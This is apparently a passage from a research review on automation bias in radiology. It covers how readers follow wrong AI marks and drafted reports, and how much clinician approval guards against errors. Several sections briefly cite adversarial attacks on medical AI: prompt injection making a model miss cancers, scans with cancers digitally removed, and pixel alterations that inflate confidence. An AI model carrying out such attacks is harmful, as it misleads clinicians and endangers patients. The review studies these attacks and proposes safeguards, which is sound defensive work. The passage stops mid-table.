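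Experience helped in every experiment that compared groups, but by varying amounts. The most experienced readers in Kim's study were unaffected by false marks. Those in Dratsch's study still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. In Pesapane's study, the most experienced readers followed the altered advice in 30% of readings when the advice came first, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced. Each group had only three radiologists in Kim's study and two in Pesapane's.

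The difference may be because Kim's software marked a place on the artery, which an expert can inspect and recognise as a harmless loop, while Dratsch's readers had to judge a category for the whole mammogram. When software misses a cancer, the reader has no marked place to inspect and no reason to look again, and Taib's readers missed many of these cancers despite their experience. In an editorial accompanying Taib's study, Paola Clauser makes a similar contrast between how experienced readers handled the false alarms and the missed cancers. She recommends that hospitals regularly retest their software on a separate set of local cases, because an update to the software or the mammography machine can change the software's accuracy without anyone noticing.

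### Better on average, worse when the software is wrong

A week after Taib's study, *Radiology* published one that seemed to contradict it. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with AI, compared with 3.76 before, matching breast specialists who used the same system. They also recalled 10.4% of women instead of 9.06%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

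The lead author, Matthew McCabe, works for DeepHealth, which makes the software. The system also allowed a breast imaging expert to review a mammogram that the software had flagged as suspicious if the radiologist decided not to recall the woman. The improvement therefore came from the software and the expert review together, and can't be credited to radiologists reading better with the software's marks. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, DeepHealth's account of what appears to be the same work, compares mammograms from before and after the system's introduction, so other changes over that time may have contributed to the improvement.

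More important for the comparison with Taib's study, McCabe and colleagues had no data on missed cancers. The safeguard could catch a cancer that the software had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed, but if the software flagged nothing, the mammogram didn't go to the expert.

The strongest evidence of average benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) summarises the final results, in which sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000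 women) than without it (1.76).

Hall (2026) explains in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that MASAI used AI for both triage and support, and compared the whole arrangement with reading by two radiologists. The trial showed that this arrangement works well in a population like Sweden's. Because each woman's mammogram went through only one of the two procedures, we can't tell how the individual women whose cancers the software missed would have fared under the other. Some women whose cancers appeared later might have been diagnosed earlier if two radiologists had read their mammograms without AI. The trial's average combines these women with the larger number who benefited.

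A simple calculation shows how software can raise the average while making readers worse whenever it is wrong. Let m be the share of cancers that the software misses:

average sensitivity = (1 − m) × sensitivity on marked cancers + m × sensitivity on missed cancers

Suppose radiologists reading alone find 70% of cancers, whether or not the software would mark them. With the software, they find 80% of the cancers it marks and 40% of those it misses. These numbers are invented, but the drop from 70% to 40% is about the size of the one in Taib's study. If the software misses 10 of every 100 cancers, the radiologists find nine more of the cancers it marks and three fewer of those it misses, so their average sensitivity rises from 70% to 76%. It would fall only if the software missed more than a quarter of the cancers.

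| Cancers the software misses | Average sensitivity with software |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 47% | 61% |

Experiments with many deliberate errors are near the bottom of this table, and screening with a good product is probably near the top, so Taib's result and MASAI's do not conflict. Pesapane argues that the person reading beside the software explains the difference between the two studies from July 2026, but the mix of right and wrong output could produce such a contrast even if every reader behaved the same way.

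The gain isn't guaranteed, however. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after seeing a first reading by either AI or another radiologist. Final accuracy was 80.8% after the AI and 85.0% after a radiologist, and sensitivity was 85.2% and 90.7%. The AI and the human first readers had found nearly the same share of cancers, so the second radiologists seem to have added less to the AI's reading than to a colleague's.

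### Errors an attacker would choose

None of these experiments included an attacked image. In some, including those by Dratsch's and Pesapane's teams, the researchers staged the wrong output, and in others the software made the errors on its own. An attacker would choose the patient and the error, so radiologists may catch attacks at a different rate than they caught these errors.

Clinicians might more easily catch an attack that misled only the software if it hid something obvious, such as a large tumour. The readers in Al-Bazzaz's study hardly ever gave up a finding they considered definitely malignant, which is encouraging. But the software had probably marked most of those cancers too, so the readers seldom had to choose between its findings and their own judgement.

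A careful attacker would pick a subtle tumour instead, because the readers in that study were most likely to change their minds about borderline findings. The attacker would also benefit from the software's good record. It is reasonable to trust software that has been right about thousands of other patients, and one altered file won't change that record. Dratsch's team needed only ten correct suggestions to make an invented product credible.

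In the laboratory, by contrast, the software was wrong so often that the readers could have grown suspicious. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which people's reliance on detection software changed with what the researchers told them about it. Radiologists who had used a reliable product for years might therefore miss more than Taib's readers did, but they might also be more careful, since a real patient would bear the consequences. To find out, researchers would have to place a few attacked scans among many ordinary ones that the software reads correctly, and compare the same radiologists' readings with and without its output.

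## Approving a drafted report

Readers in the mammography experiments judged a mark or a category, but a radiologist approving a draft report has to check every statement against the image and notice anything the draft leaves out. Researchers have measured how fast radiologists work with drafts, how often they accept them and how good the signed reports are. None of the studies described below gives the share of planted errors that radiologists caught. The evidence comes from reader experiments on stored images and from a few hospitals that used drafts in live practice.

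### One draft with three errors

Suppose a patient with a cough has a chest X-ray. It shows a little fluid around the left lung and a 15 mm nodule in the upper right lung, but is otherwise normal. The model drafts a five-sentence report.

| Draft | X-ray | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is normal in size. | Normal heart | None |
| There is a small amount of fluid around the right lung. | Fluid around the left lung | Wrong side |
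| There is a patch of pneumonia in the middle of the left lung. | No pneumonia | Invented finding |
| There is no pneumothorax. | No pneumothorax | None |
| The ribs are intact. | Intact ribs | None |
| (No sentence) | Nodule in the upper right lung | Omission |

The invented pneumonia is the easiest error to catch because the drafted sentence gives its location. The radiologist looks there, sees normal lung and deletes the sentence.

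If a draft reports fluid on the right when it is on the left, the radiologist has to make two corrections: delete the false statement and add the fluid on the left. A radiologist who checks only the right lung, sees no fluid and deletes the sentence leaves the fluid out of the report.

Nothing in the draft draws attention to the upper right lung, so a radiologist could check all five sentences perfectly and still sign a report that omits the nodule. A sentence such as "the lungs are otherwise clear" would turn the omission into a false statement, but checking that sentence would still require searching both lungs.

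Software that only marks images can also miss the nodule, as the mammography software missed cancers, but the radiologist still writes the report. When the software drafts the report, the omission stays in the signed version unless the radiologist adds the nodule.

*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, an evaluation of a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, warns that an omitted nodule or an invented finding can lead the treating doctor toward the wrong diagnosis. It also warns that a finding reported on the wrong side can lead to a procedure on the wrong side of the chest.

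Small chances of missing each error add up over a whole report. Suppose a radiologist corrects 90% of invented findings, 90% of wrong sides and 60% of omissions, and that catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching another. The chance of correcting all three is:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.49

So this fairly careful radiologist would sign a report with at least one of the errors about half the time. The percentages are invented because the drafting studies don't report real ones.

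### When radiologists are looking for errors

Two experiments asked radiologists to find errors in reports, which is easier than approving a report because they know there are errors to find. Gertz and colleagues put 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports and asked six radiologists to find them, according to Imaging Technology News. The errors included omissions, insertions, left-right mix-ups and spelling mistakes. The two senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors on average, and the other four found 80.0%.

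A proofreader without the X-ray can find a spelling mistake, or a mix-up of left and right if the report contradicts itself. The five-sentence draft is consistent and well written, so a person or program that checks only the text cannot find its three errors.

In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked up chest and abdominal reports that contained planted errors, without knowing how many there were. They logged an average of 2.7 errors per reading when a report had three or four planted errors, and 4.2 when it had five to seven. Each average is below the minimum for its group, so the radiologists must have overlooked some errors or counted several as one. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports without planted errors, so they weren't just inclined to find fault.

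The radiologists also disagreed with the researchers about which errors mattered. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations they logged as insignificant, since an added finding is often benign. Judging a draft by its significant errors alone is therefore risky, because the count depends heavily on who grades them.

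Correcting an error also takes more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The task wasn't medical, but some corrections to a drafted report also take extra work. Deleting the pneumonia takes a second, whereas adding the nodule means describing its size and position and perhaps recommending a CT scan.

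Sánchez considers it plausible that well-written text makes automation bias worse, because fluent language can convey more confidence than the output warrants, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Errors in ordinary drafts

Drafts contain many errors even when nobody has attacked the image. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from five medical VLMs with radiologists' reports for the same 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Each model received only one frontal X-ray per patient. Three thoracic radiologists rated all six reports for each patient without knowing their sources.

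The table gives percentages of about 1,430 ratings, three for each patient. A "serious miss" is a clinically significant disagreement that the rater did not consider an understandable mistake.

| Source | Unsupported content | Serious miss | Acceptable as is or after minor revision | Acceptable as is |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiologists | 0.1 | 13.9 | 74.3 | 43.5 |
| AIRead | 0.3 | 5.3 | 84.5 | 58.2 |
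| MedGemma | 5.4 | 16.8 | 71.4 | 42.9 |
| Lingshu | 11.0 | 43.0 | 41.1 | 25.3 |
| MedVersa | 12.3 | 25.9 | 63.7 | 39.7 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 65.6 | 37.3 |

Four of the models invented content in 5.4% to 17.4% of ratings, compared with 0.3% for AIRead and 0.1% for the radiologists. Lim and colleagues call this hallucination and define it narrowly, as content that nobody could get from one frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, a side view, the patient's history or a measurement. When MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that a patient didn't have, they counted it as a false positive. The invented pneumonia in the five-sentence draft wouldn't count as a hallucination either.

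The definition also favours the radiologists. Lim and colleagues excluded patients whose original reports compared the X-ray with an earlier one or relied heavily on clinical information, and they left reports with measurements out of this count. This removed most of the radiologists' reports that could have met the definition, although the comparisons in those reports were presumably real. Lim and colleagues attributed even the single rating behind the 0.1% to a reviewer's interpretation of a false positive.

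False findings in the ordinary sense were much more common. Every patient also had a chest CT on the same day, and 221 of them had no lung opacity on it (a hazy or solid patch of the kind that pneumonia causes). MedGemma's drafts reported an opacity in 116 of these patients, AIRead's drafts in 65 and the radiologists' reports in 33. So AIRead's 0.3% doesn't mean that its drafts rarely contain false findings.

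Omissions were common in all the reports. Of the 257 patients with an opacity on CT, the radiologists' reports missed it in 101, AIRead's drafts in 57 and Lingshu's in 215. Of the 112 patients with a nodule or mass, the radiologists' reports mentioned it in 23, AIRead's in 41 and Lingshu's in one. Some of these findings are invisible on an X-ray, so nobody could have reported them all. But Lingshu also missed all nine cases of pneumothorax, seven of which the radiologists found.

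The radiologists may have done worse than usual because a national strike by trainee doctors increased the senior radiologists' workload during the last year of the study. But some of them may have seen the CT before they finished the X-ray report, which would have helped. At least one author is affiliated with AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, so an independent team should repeat the comparison before a hospital relies on AIRead's lead over the radiologists.

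A draft's length partly determines how long it takes to check. The median length was five words for the radiologists' reports, ten for AIRead's drafts and 275 for MedGemma's. A radiologist using MedGemma would typically have to check far more text than colleagues at the same hospital write. The difference in length must also have made it fairly easy for the raters to guess the source of some reports, which weakens the blinding.

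### "Acceptable" and "needs no revision"

The last two columns of the table use different standards for an "acceptable" report. The looser standard was met if a radiologist could use the report after limited edits, and the stricter one only if it needed no edits. AIRead's drafts met the looser standard in 84.5% of ratings and the stricter one in 58.2%. In about 26% of ratings, therefore, the rater considered the draft usable only if someone corrected it.

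The acceptance rate of 84.5% therefore applies only if radiologists read AIRead's drafts carefully. If they began to sign the drafts without reading them, the relevant figure would be at most 58.2%.

The choice of standard can also change which reports look better. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, Hwang and colleagues had seven thoracic radiologists judge AI-generated and radiologist-written chest X-ray reports without a reference report. ReachMD gives the results as 88.4% for the AI reports and 89.2% for the radiologists' under the looser standard. Under the stricter standard, the AI reports did worse.

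A report can need revision without being wrong. Lim's raters would have edited more than half of the reports that their own colleagues had signed, and some of those edits would have been matters of style. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed reports, and only 74 of their 369 corrections to AI-generated reports (20%) were made by more than one of them. For the original reports, the share was 15%. The radiologists may have had different standards, or each may have overlooked errors that another noticed.

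A report that a radiologist accepts without changes can also be wrong. If the radiologist doesn't see the nodule, a draft without it looks perfect. The acceptance rate combines drafts that deserved approval with drafts whose errors nobody noticed:

acceptance rate = c × (share of correct drafts accepted) + (1 − c) × (share of wrong drafts accepted)

Here c is the share of correct drafts. The second term is dangerous, and researchers can't separate it from the first without knowing which drafts were wrong.

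Raters' preference for a report also doesn't show that it is free of errors. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describe an experiment in which raters judged AI-generated chest X-ray reports at least as good as clinicians' reports in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another. Clinically significant errors still occurred in both the AI-generated and the clinicians' reports.

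### Planted errors in CT drafts

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing whether radiologists catch errors in drafts. One board-certified radiologist and two trainees reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half the reports from a standard template describing a normal chest and the other half from a simulated AI draft.

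The researchers made the drafts from the original reports rather than the scans. GPT-4 inserted the reported findings into the normal template, and in half the cases it also added one to three errors, such as a false finding or a missing one. The readers edited and signed the drafts. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

With the drafts, the median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with drafts (about eight errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with templates (about 11 in 29). That difference could easily be due to chance. With so few reports, the experiment could also have missed an increase in errors caused by the drafts.

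Acosta and colleagues measured speed and final quality but not the share of planted errors that readers caught, which can't be worked out from their figures. If about half of the 30 drafts contained errors, the readers faced between 15 and 45 errors. At most eight significant errors remained in the finished reports, and some of those may have been the readers' own mistakes. The count also leaves out planted errors that the reviewing radiologist considered insignificant. In *RadMatch*, radiologists judged most invented findings insignificant.

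The display may have helped the readers catch invented findings more than omitted ones, which were already harder to notice. It highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, real or not, so an invented tumour would stand out. If the draft omitted a tumour, the template's normal sentence would stay in place without a highlight.

Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, the company whose CT software supports report drafting, and one of the four co-founded it. The authors describe the experiment as a pilot and call for a larger trial with real AI drafts.

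### Acceptance that rises with practice

In September 2025, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues published a study of how radiologists' behaviour changes as they get used to drafts. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR, a research model, and two more radiologists rated the quality of the results. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 seconds at the end. The share of drafts that radiologists approved without revision rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

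The reading times compare the beginning of the experiment with the end, so practice with the task could explain some of the improvement. The rise in acceptance is harder to interpret. Suppose that 60% of the drafts were correct throughout, and that at first the radiologists accepted 85% of the correct drafts and 9% of the wrong ones:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.546

Acceptance could then have risen to 60.2% in a harmless way, if the radiologists stopped making needless edits and accepted 94% of the correct drafts. It could also have risen because they became less careful and accepted 23% of the wrong drafts instead of 9%:

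0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.602

In the second case, the radiologists would approve more than twice as many wrong drafts, but the acceptance rate would be the same. Hong and colleagues write that the higher acceptance did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and they recommend further research on whether long exposure changes what radiologists are willing to approve. Radiology Business and Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describe the study as measuring speed, acceptance and quality, not the share of planted errors caught.

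The radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% of those for abnormal ones. The lower rate for abnormal X-rays makes sense because they contain more to describe, so their drafts need more editing.

An earlier experiment by Hong's team compared reading with and without drafts on 758 chest X-rays. Drafts reduced reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. In a subset of 258 cases, they also raised the radiologists' sensitivity for abnormalities of the lining around the lungs from 77.7% to 87.4%. The sensitivity result is better evidence than an acceptance rate because it measures how often radiologists detected real abnormalities.

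The drafts also changed how the radiologists labeled what they saw. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* shows an X-ray for which the draft mentioned scattered calcifications, which are usually harmless. Four of the five radiologists then wrote "granulomatous calcifications" in their reports, and only one kept a nodule as a finding. The draft saved the patient a needless follow-up if it was right, but led four radiologists to drop a nodule if it was wrong.

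### Drafts in working hospitals

Northwestern University's *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) tested a model's draft reports in the care of real patients across a 12-hospital system. It compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with the model against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used it. The average time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a 15.5% gain in efficiency. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no such change over the same period, which makes it more likely that the drafts caused the improvement.

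Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which half had been written with drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Corrections to signed reports were equally rare, with 16 before the model was introduced and 17 after.

This is good evidence that drafts didn't make reporting much worse in those hospitals, but it doesn't show how many draft errors the radiologists caught. Huang and colleagues planted no errors and did not randomise the X-rays. The correction rate, about 0.14%, includes only errors that somebody later noticed and fixed. In Seoul, the raters found a serious miss in 13.9% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. The hospitals and definitions differ, but a gap that large suggests most errors never lead to a formal correction.

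For a typical chest X-ray, the radiologists added, removed or replaced words equal to 31% of the draft's length, and for other body parts the figure was 63%. These edits included rewording as well as corrections, so a heavily edited draft may still contain an error that the radiologist overlooked.

A separate part of the study shows why the signed report is a poor standard for judging a draft. Huang and colleagues used the model's drafts to flag unexpected cases of pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. The radiologists' final reports on 97,651 X-rays contained 33 such cases, and the system had flagged 24 of them. In most of the other nine, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small or uncertain, and the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. If both the draft and the radiologist had missed a pneumothorax, the patient would have been counted as healthy. The system's sensitivity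 of 72.7% therefore doesn't account for errors that remained in the signed reports.

A smaller study in China had a better comparison. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two junior radiologists reported each of 296 patients' X-rays, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports written with drafts scored 4.36 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.12 for those written without, and took 18.3% less time. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before the hospital used them. This study also measured speed, preference and quality, and did not plant errors in the drafts.

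Radiologists using drafts sometimes work much faster than in any of these studies. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median reporting time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal chest X-rays. Radiologists probably saved much of this time by not having to write the report. But a draft that wrongly calls a chest normal contains no abnormal finding to check, so the radiologist can catch the error only by searching the image. Twelve seconds leaves little time for that search, and the reporting times don't show how many abnormal X-rays the radiologists passed as normal.

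Drafts don't always save time either. In one experiment that Huang, Zhu and Ni describe, radiologists took 18.29 seconds to edit a drafted summary, compared with 12.20 seconds for the human baseline, and changed about twice as many words. Their review includes 101 studies of report-writing models, and clinicians supervised the drafting in only 15. They judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence on safety as very low.

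### Drafts from attacked images

None of the studies reported here asked clinicians to approve a draft that a model had written from an attacked image. Irshad and colleagues made models omit nodules from CT reports, but they measured only the models' output and did not test how radiologists responded to it. The radiologists in Mirsky's study read forged scans without a draft. An experiment that combines attacks with clinician approval may exist, particularly as a preprint, but researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

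The nearest evidence comes from *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, an October 2026 preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues. It tested conversations with AI about patients with life-threatening brain conditions, not image reports. Harmful decisions among the 225 physicians rose from 2% with aligned assistance to 49% with adversarial assistance.

An attacker who could choose the error would probably make the draft omit a finding, because the draft would then look like the many genuine reports of normal scans.

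Researchers could adapt an existing study design to measure how often radiologists would sign such a draft. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read the same 50 chest X-rays with and without AI assistance, in random order. Researchers could generate a few of the drafts from attacked copies of the X-rays, show the radiologists the originals, and count how many of the errors remained in the signed reports.

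## How much protection a clinician's approval adds

Nobody appears to have measured how often radiologists sign drafts from attacked images, so estimating how much sign-off protects patients means combining separate measurements of models and clinicians. A wrong read enters the patient's record when the model makes an error and the clinician then approves it:

P(approved wrong read) = P(model is wrong) × P(clinician approves, given that the model is wrong)

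If a model is wrong about 10 of 100 patients and the clinician approves 4 of those 10 reads, the chance that a patient gets a wrong read with a clinician's approval is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. The formula holds even if the model and the clinician tend to fail on the same patients. It is hard to find a realistic value for the share of wrong reads that clinicians approve. The evidence below comes from reader experiments, tests on stored reports, legal texts and an experiment with mock jurors.

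### Why unaided accuracy is the wrong number

Clinicians' accuracy without software can overestimate how many of the software's errors they will catch. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when working alone to 39% on cancers that the software had missed. They therefore missed about 61% of those cancers, twice the 29% expected from their accuracy without software.

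The shortcut can fail because images that are hard for software may also be hard for people, and because the software's output may change how people read. Taib's comparison largely removes the first reason, because the 71% also comes from cancers that the software missed. The gap reflects the software's influence and anything else that changed between the two rounds of reading.

Other experiments found gaps of different sizes. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested five radiologists on chest X-rays. On four X-rays with lung cancer, they missed an estimated 2.7% when they read alone and 33.0% when supposed AI software called the images normal. The paper also cites an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which used separate groups of readers. When the software had missed a cancer, 21% of readers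 who used it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of those who read without it.

The table shows how much the choice of reader experiment matters. It multiplies GPT-4o's 89% miss rate in the prompt injection experiment on cancer images by the clinicians' miss rates from each reader experiment.

| Reader experiment | Missed when reading alone | Missed after the software missed it | 89% × rate alone | 89% × rate with software |
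|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Taib and colleagues | 29% | 61% | 26% | 54% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 2.7% | 33% | 2% | 29% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 54% | 79% | 48% | 70% |

With Taib's figures, about 26% of cancers would be missed by both the model and the clinician if clinicians missed cancers at the rate they do when reading alone, and about 54% if they missed them at the rate observed with the software. These percentages combine results from unrelated studies and are not an estimate of what would happen in a hospital. The 89% comes from a general-purpose 2024 model and 18 patients with easily visible cancers. The clinicians read different images, and their software gave marks or labels instead of written reports.

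An attacked scan might be easier or harder for the clinician than these figures suggest. A radiologist would probably notice an obvious liver tumour that a draft left out, which would make the second term smaller. But if the attacker erased the tumour from the scan itself, the second term would be close to 1. In Mirsky's study, radiologists misdiagnosed 90% of patients whose cancers had been digitally removed. In that case, checking the scan's provenance helps more than reading it more carefully.

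Adversarial training can reduce how often a model is wrong, but clinicians may then approve a larger share of its remaining errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is wrong about 2% of patients and clinicians approve 30% of its errors, so 0.6% of patients get an approved wrong read. If a better model is wrong about only 1%, but clinicians trust it more and approve 60% of its errors, the result is still 0.6%. A hospital therefore needs to measure both the model's error rate and the share of errors clinicians approve after an update.

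### Keeping the software's answer on record

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether the display and record-keeping affected how often radiologists caught the software's errors. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. In the first session they had no software. In the other three, each image was labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter read the label aloud. The radiologists thought the labels came from real AI programs, but a researcher had chosen them and made 12 of the 90 wrong.

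In one session, the experimenter told the radiologists that the software's results would be deleted. In two others, the experimenter said the results would be kept, and in the last of these a box also marked the suspicious area on images labelled abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "Normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the label was wrongly "Abnormal" |
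|---|---:|---:|
| No software | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels increased both kinds of error in every condition, although the increase in needless CTs with the box was not quite statistically significant. Five radiologists each read four images of wrongly labelled cancers per session, which gives only 20 readings, so the percentages in that column are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0%, which like the others is an estimate from a statistical model rather than a simple share, runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

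Telling the radiologists that the software's result would be deleted significantly reduced needless CTs, from 86.0% to 80.5%. Missed cancers also fell, but that reduction could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict the software if there is a record of the disagreement. The radiologists faced no real lawsuits in the experiment, so the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

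Deleting the model's results adds almost no reading time, but it would destroy evidence that investigators would need to find out which patients an attack had affected. A restricted log might preserve that evidence, but radiologists who knew about it might behave as they do when results stay on record.

The rate of missed cancers was 20.7% with the box and 33.0% without it. This is surprising because images wrongly labelled normal had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the difference, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times. The paper lists fewer false positives as a benefit of the box, but that difference was not significant.

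### Reading the image first

There is only weak evidence that having clinicians decide before the software shows its output reduces its influence on what they see. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists adopted the altered advice about a third of the time, whether they saw it before or after making their own decision.

Reading a mammogram before seeing the software's output could also use up the time that software saves. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, a pair of radiologists took an average of 21 seconds per mammogram without software and 13 seconds with it. Reading without software and then with it would take up to 34 seconds. The saving isn't certain, because these times only run up to the decision to flag a mammogram. An earlier study they cite found that reading took longer with software, 72 seconds instead of 63.

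A hospital could instead ask the radiologist to click "normal" or "abnormal" before the draft appears. The click would take a second or two, but the radiologist would still have to look at the whole image first. The hospital would then have a record of every case in which the radiologist clicked "abnormal" but signed a normal report.

### Adding a second reader

A second radiologist helps most if the first one's mistake doesn't affect them. Suppose either reader can stop an error and their mistakes are unrelated. Using the figures from Taib's experiment, a second reader who doesn't see the software's output would miss 29% of the remaining cancers:

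0.89 × 0.61 × 0.29 = 0.16

If the second reader also sees the output, and misses 61%, the result is:

0.89 × 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.33

So hiding the output from the second reader would halve the share of cancers that everyone misses. Both results are optimistic, because a tumour that one radiologist overlooks is often hard for another to see. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, pairs of readers found fewer cancers when both members used the software than when they worked without it.

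Second readers don't necessarily defer more to software than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong first read by AI as after a wrong first read by a radiologist. For example, if second readers corrected 40% of radiologists' errors, doubling the odds would mean they corrected about 57% of the AI's. Final decisions were still less accurate overall after an AI read, because the AI raised more false alarms.

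A full second reading roughly doubles the reading work, and settling disagreements takes more time. Many screening programmes want to use AI to avoid this extra work. The same paper describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI. This halved the number of independent human readings without reducing cancer detection, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, in which clinicians resolve a disagreement. In another evaluation, total human readings fell by 41% and arbitration rose by 11%.

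When AI is used as an independent reader, a radiologist reads the same mammogram without seeing the AI's output and can still flag a cancer that an attack made the AI miss. But the people who settle the disagreement will see both opinions, and they may side with the AI.

### Planting test errors

A hospital can measure the second term directly by showing its own radiologists known errors. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. A hospital could take old scans with confirmed findings, pair them with wrong drafts, and add them to the worklist. The system would have to intercept each signed test report before it reached a doctor or a patient's file.

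If one read in 100 were a test, reading time would rise by about 1%. A radiologist who approved 100 reports a day would then see one test a day. After 100 tests, a measured catch rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. One radiologist would need 100 working days to complete 100 tests. A team of ten would need only ten, but the team's average could hide one very trusting reader.

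The tests should include missed findings, invented findings and findings placed on the wrong side of the body, because a radiologist may catch one kind of error and miss another. The tests might also make radiologists more careful, since any draft could be a test. But radiologists who expect errors might also reject more of the software's correct findings. None of the experiments described here tested planted errors in routine work, so a hospital would need to monitor both effects.

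### Showing uncertainty and slowing down

According to Imaging Technology News (2023), Thomas Dratsch's team proposed showing users how confident the software is. The team did not test this. Technology Networks reports that researchers connected with Gommers' eye-tracking study are working out when to show the AI's support and how to identify when its confidence is low.

Showing clinicians the model's confidence score could help them catch ordinary errors if low scores prompt a second look, but it is much less likely to help against an attack. The models that Güler and colleagues attacked had similar or higher confidence scores when they were wrong, and an attacker can alter pixels to raise the false answer's score. A high score on an attacked image would make the clinician less careful.

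Another option is to lower the threshold at which the software marks something. Taib and colleagues favour setting thresholds to reduce missed cancers, since readers often dismiss false marks. But a lower threshold may produce more marks. AuntMinnie reports median reading times of 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Nine seconds on each of 100 mammograms would add 15 minutes.

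A minimum reading time would address the risk that radiologists approve normal-looking drafts too quickly. In the study of AI-sorted worklists, the median reporting time for normal chest X-rays was 12 seconds. Raising it to 25 seconds would add about 22 minutes per 100 X-rays. The radiologist might spend that time searching the lungs or just waiting for the approval button to unlock, so meeting the minimum would be weak evidence of a careful reading.

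If tiredness is the problem, limiting the number of scans per shift might work better. Brady and colleagues warn that automation bias may be worse when a department has too few radiologists to supervise the software properly. But a limit there would delay other patients' reports unless the hospital hired more staff.

### Software that checks the report

Extra radiologist time is expensive, so several teams have tested whether a language model can check the finished report. The results depend heavily on which errors the researchers included.

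*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, June 2026) tested both models on errors in 256 radiology reports. The researchers made four versions of each report, each with a different kind of error. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the 1,024 errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. The table gives the range across X-ray, CT and MRI reports.

| Error | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
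|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong location, such as left instead of right | 49–82% | 34–67% |
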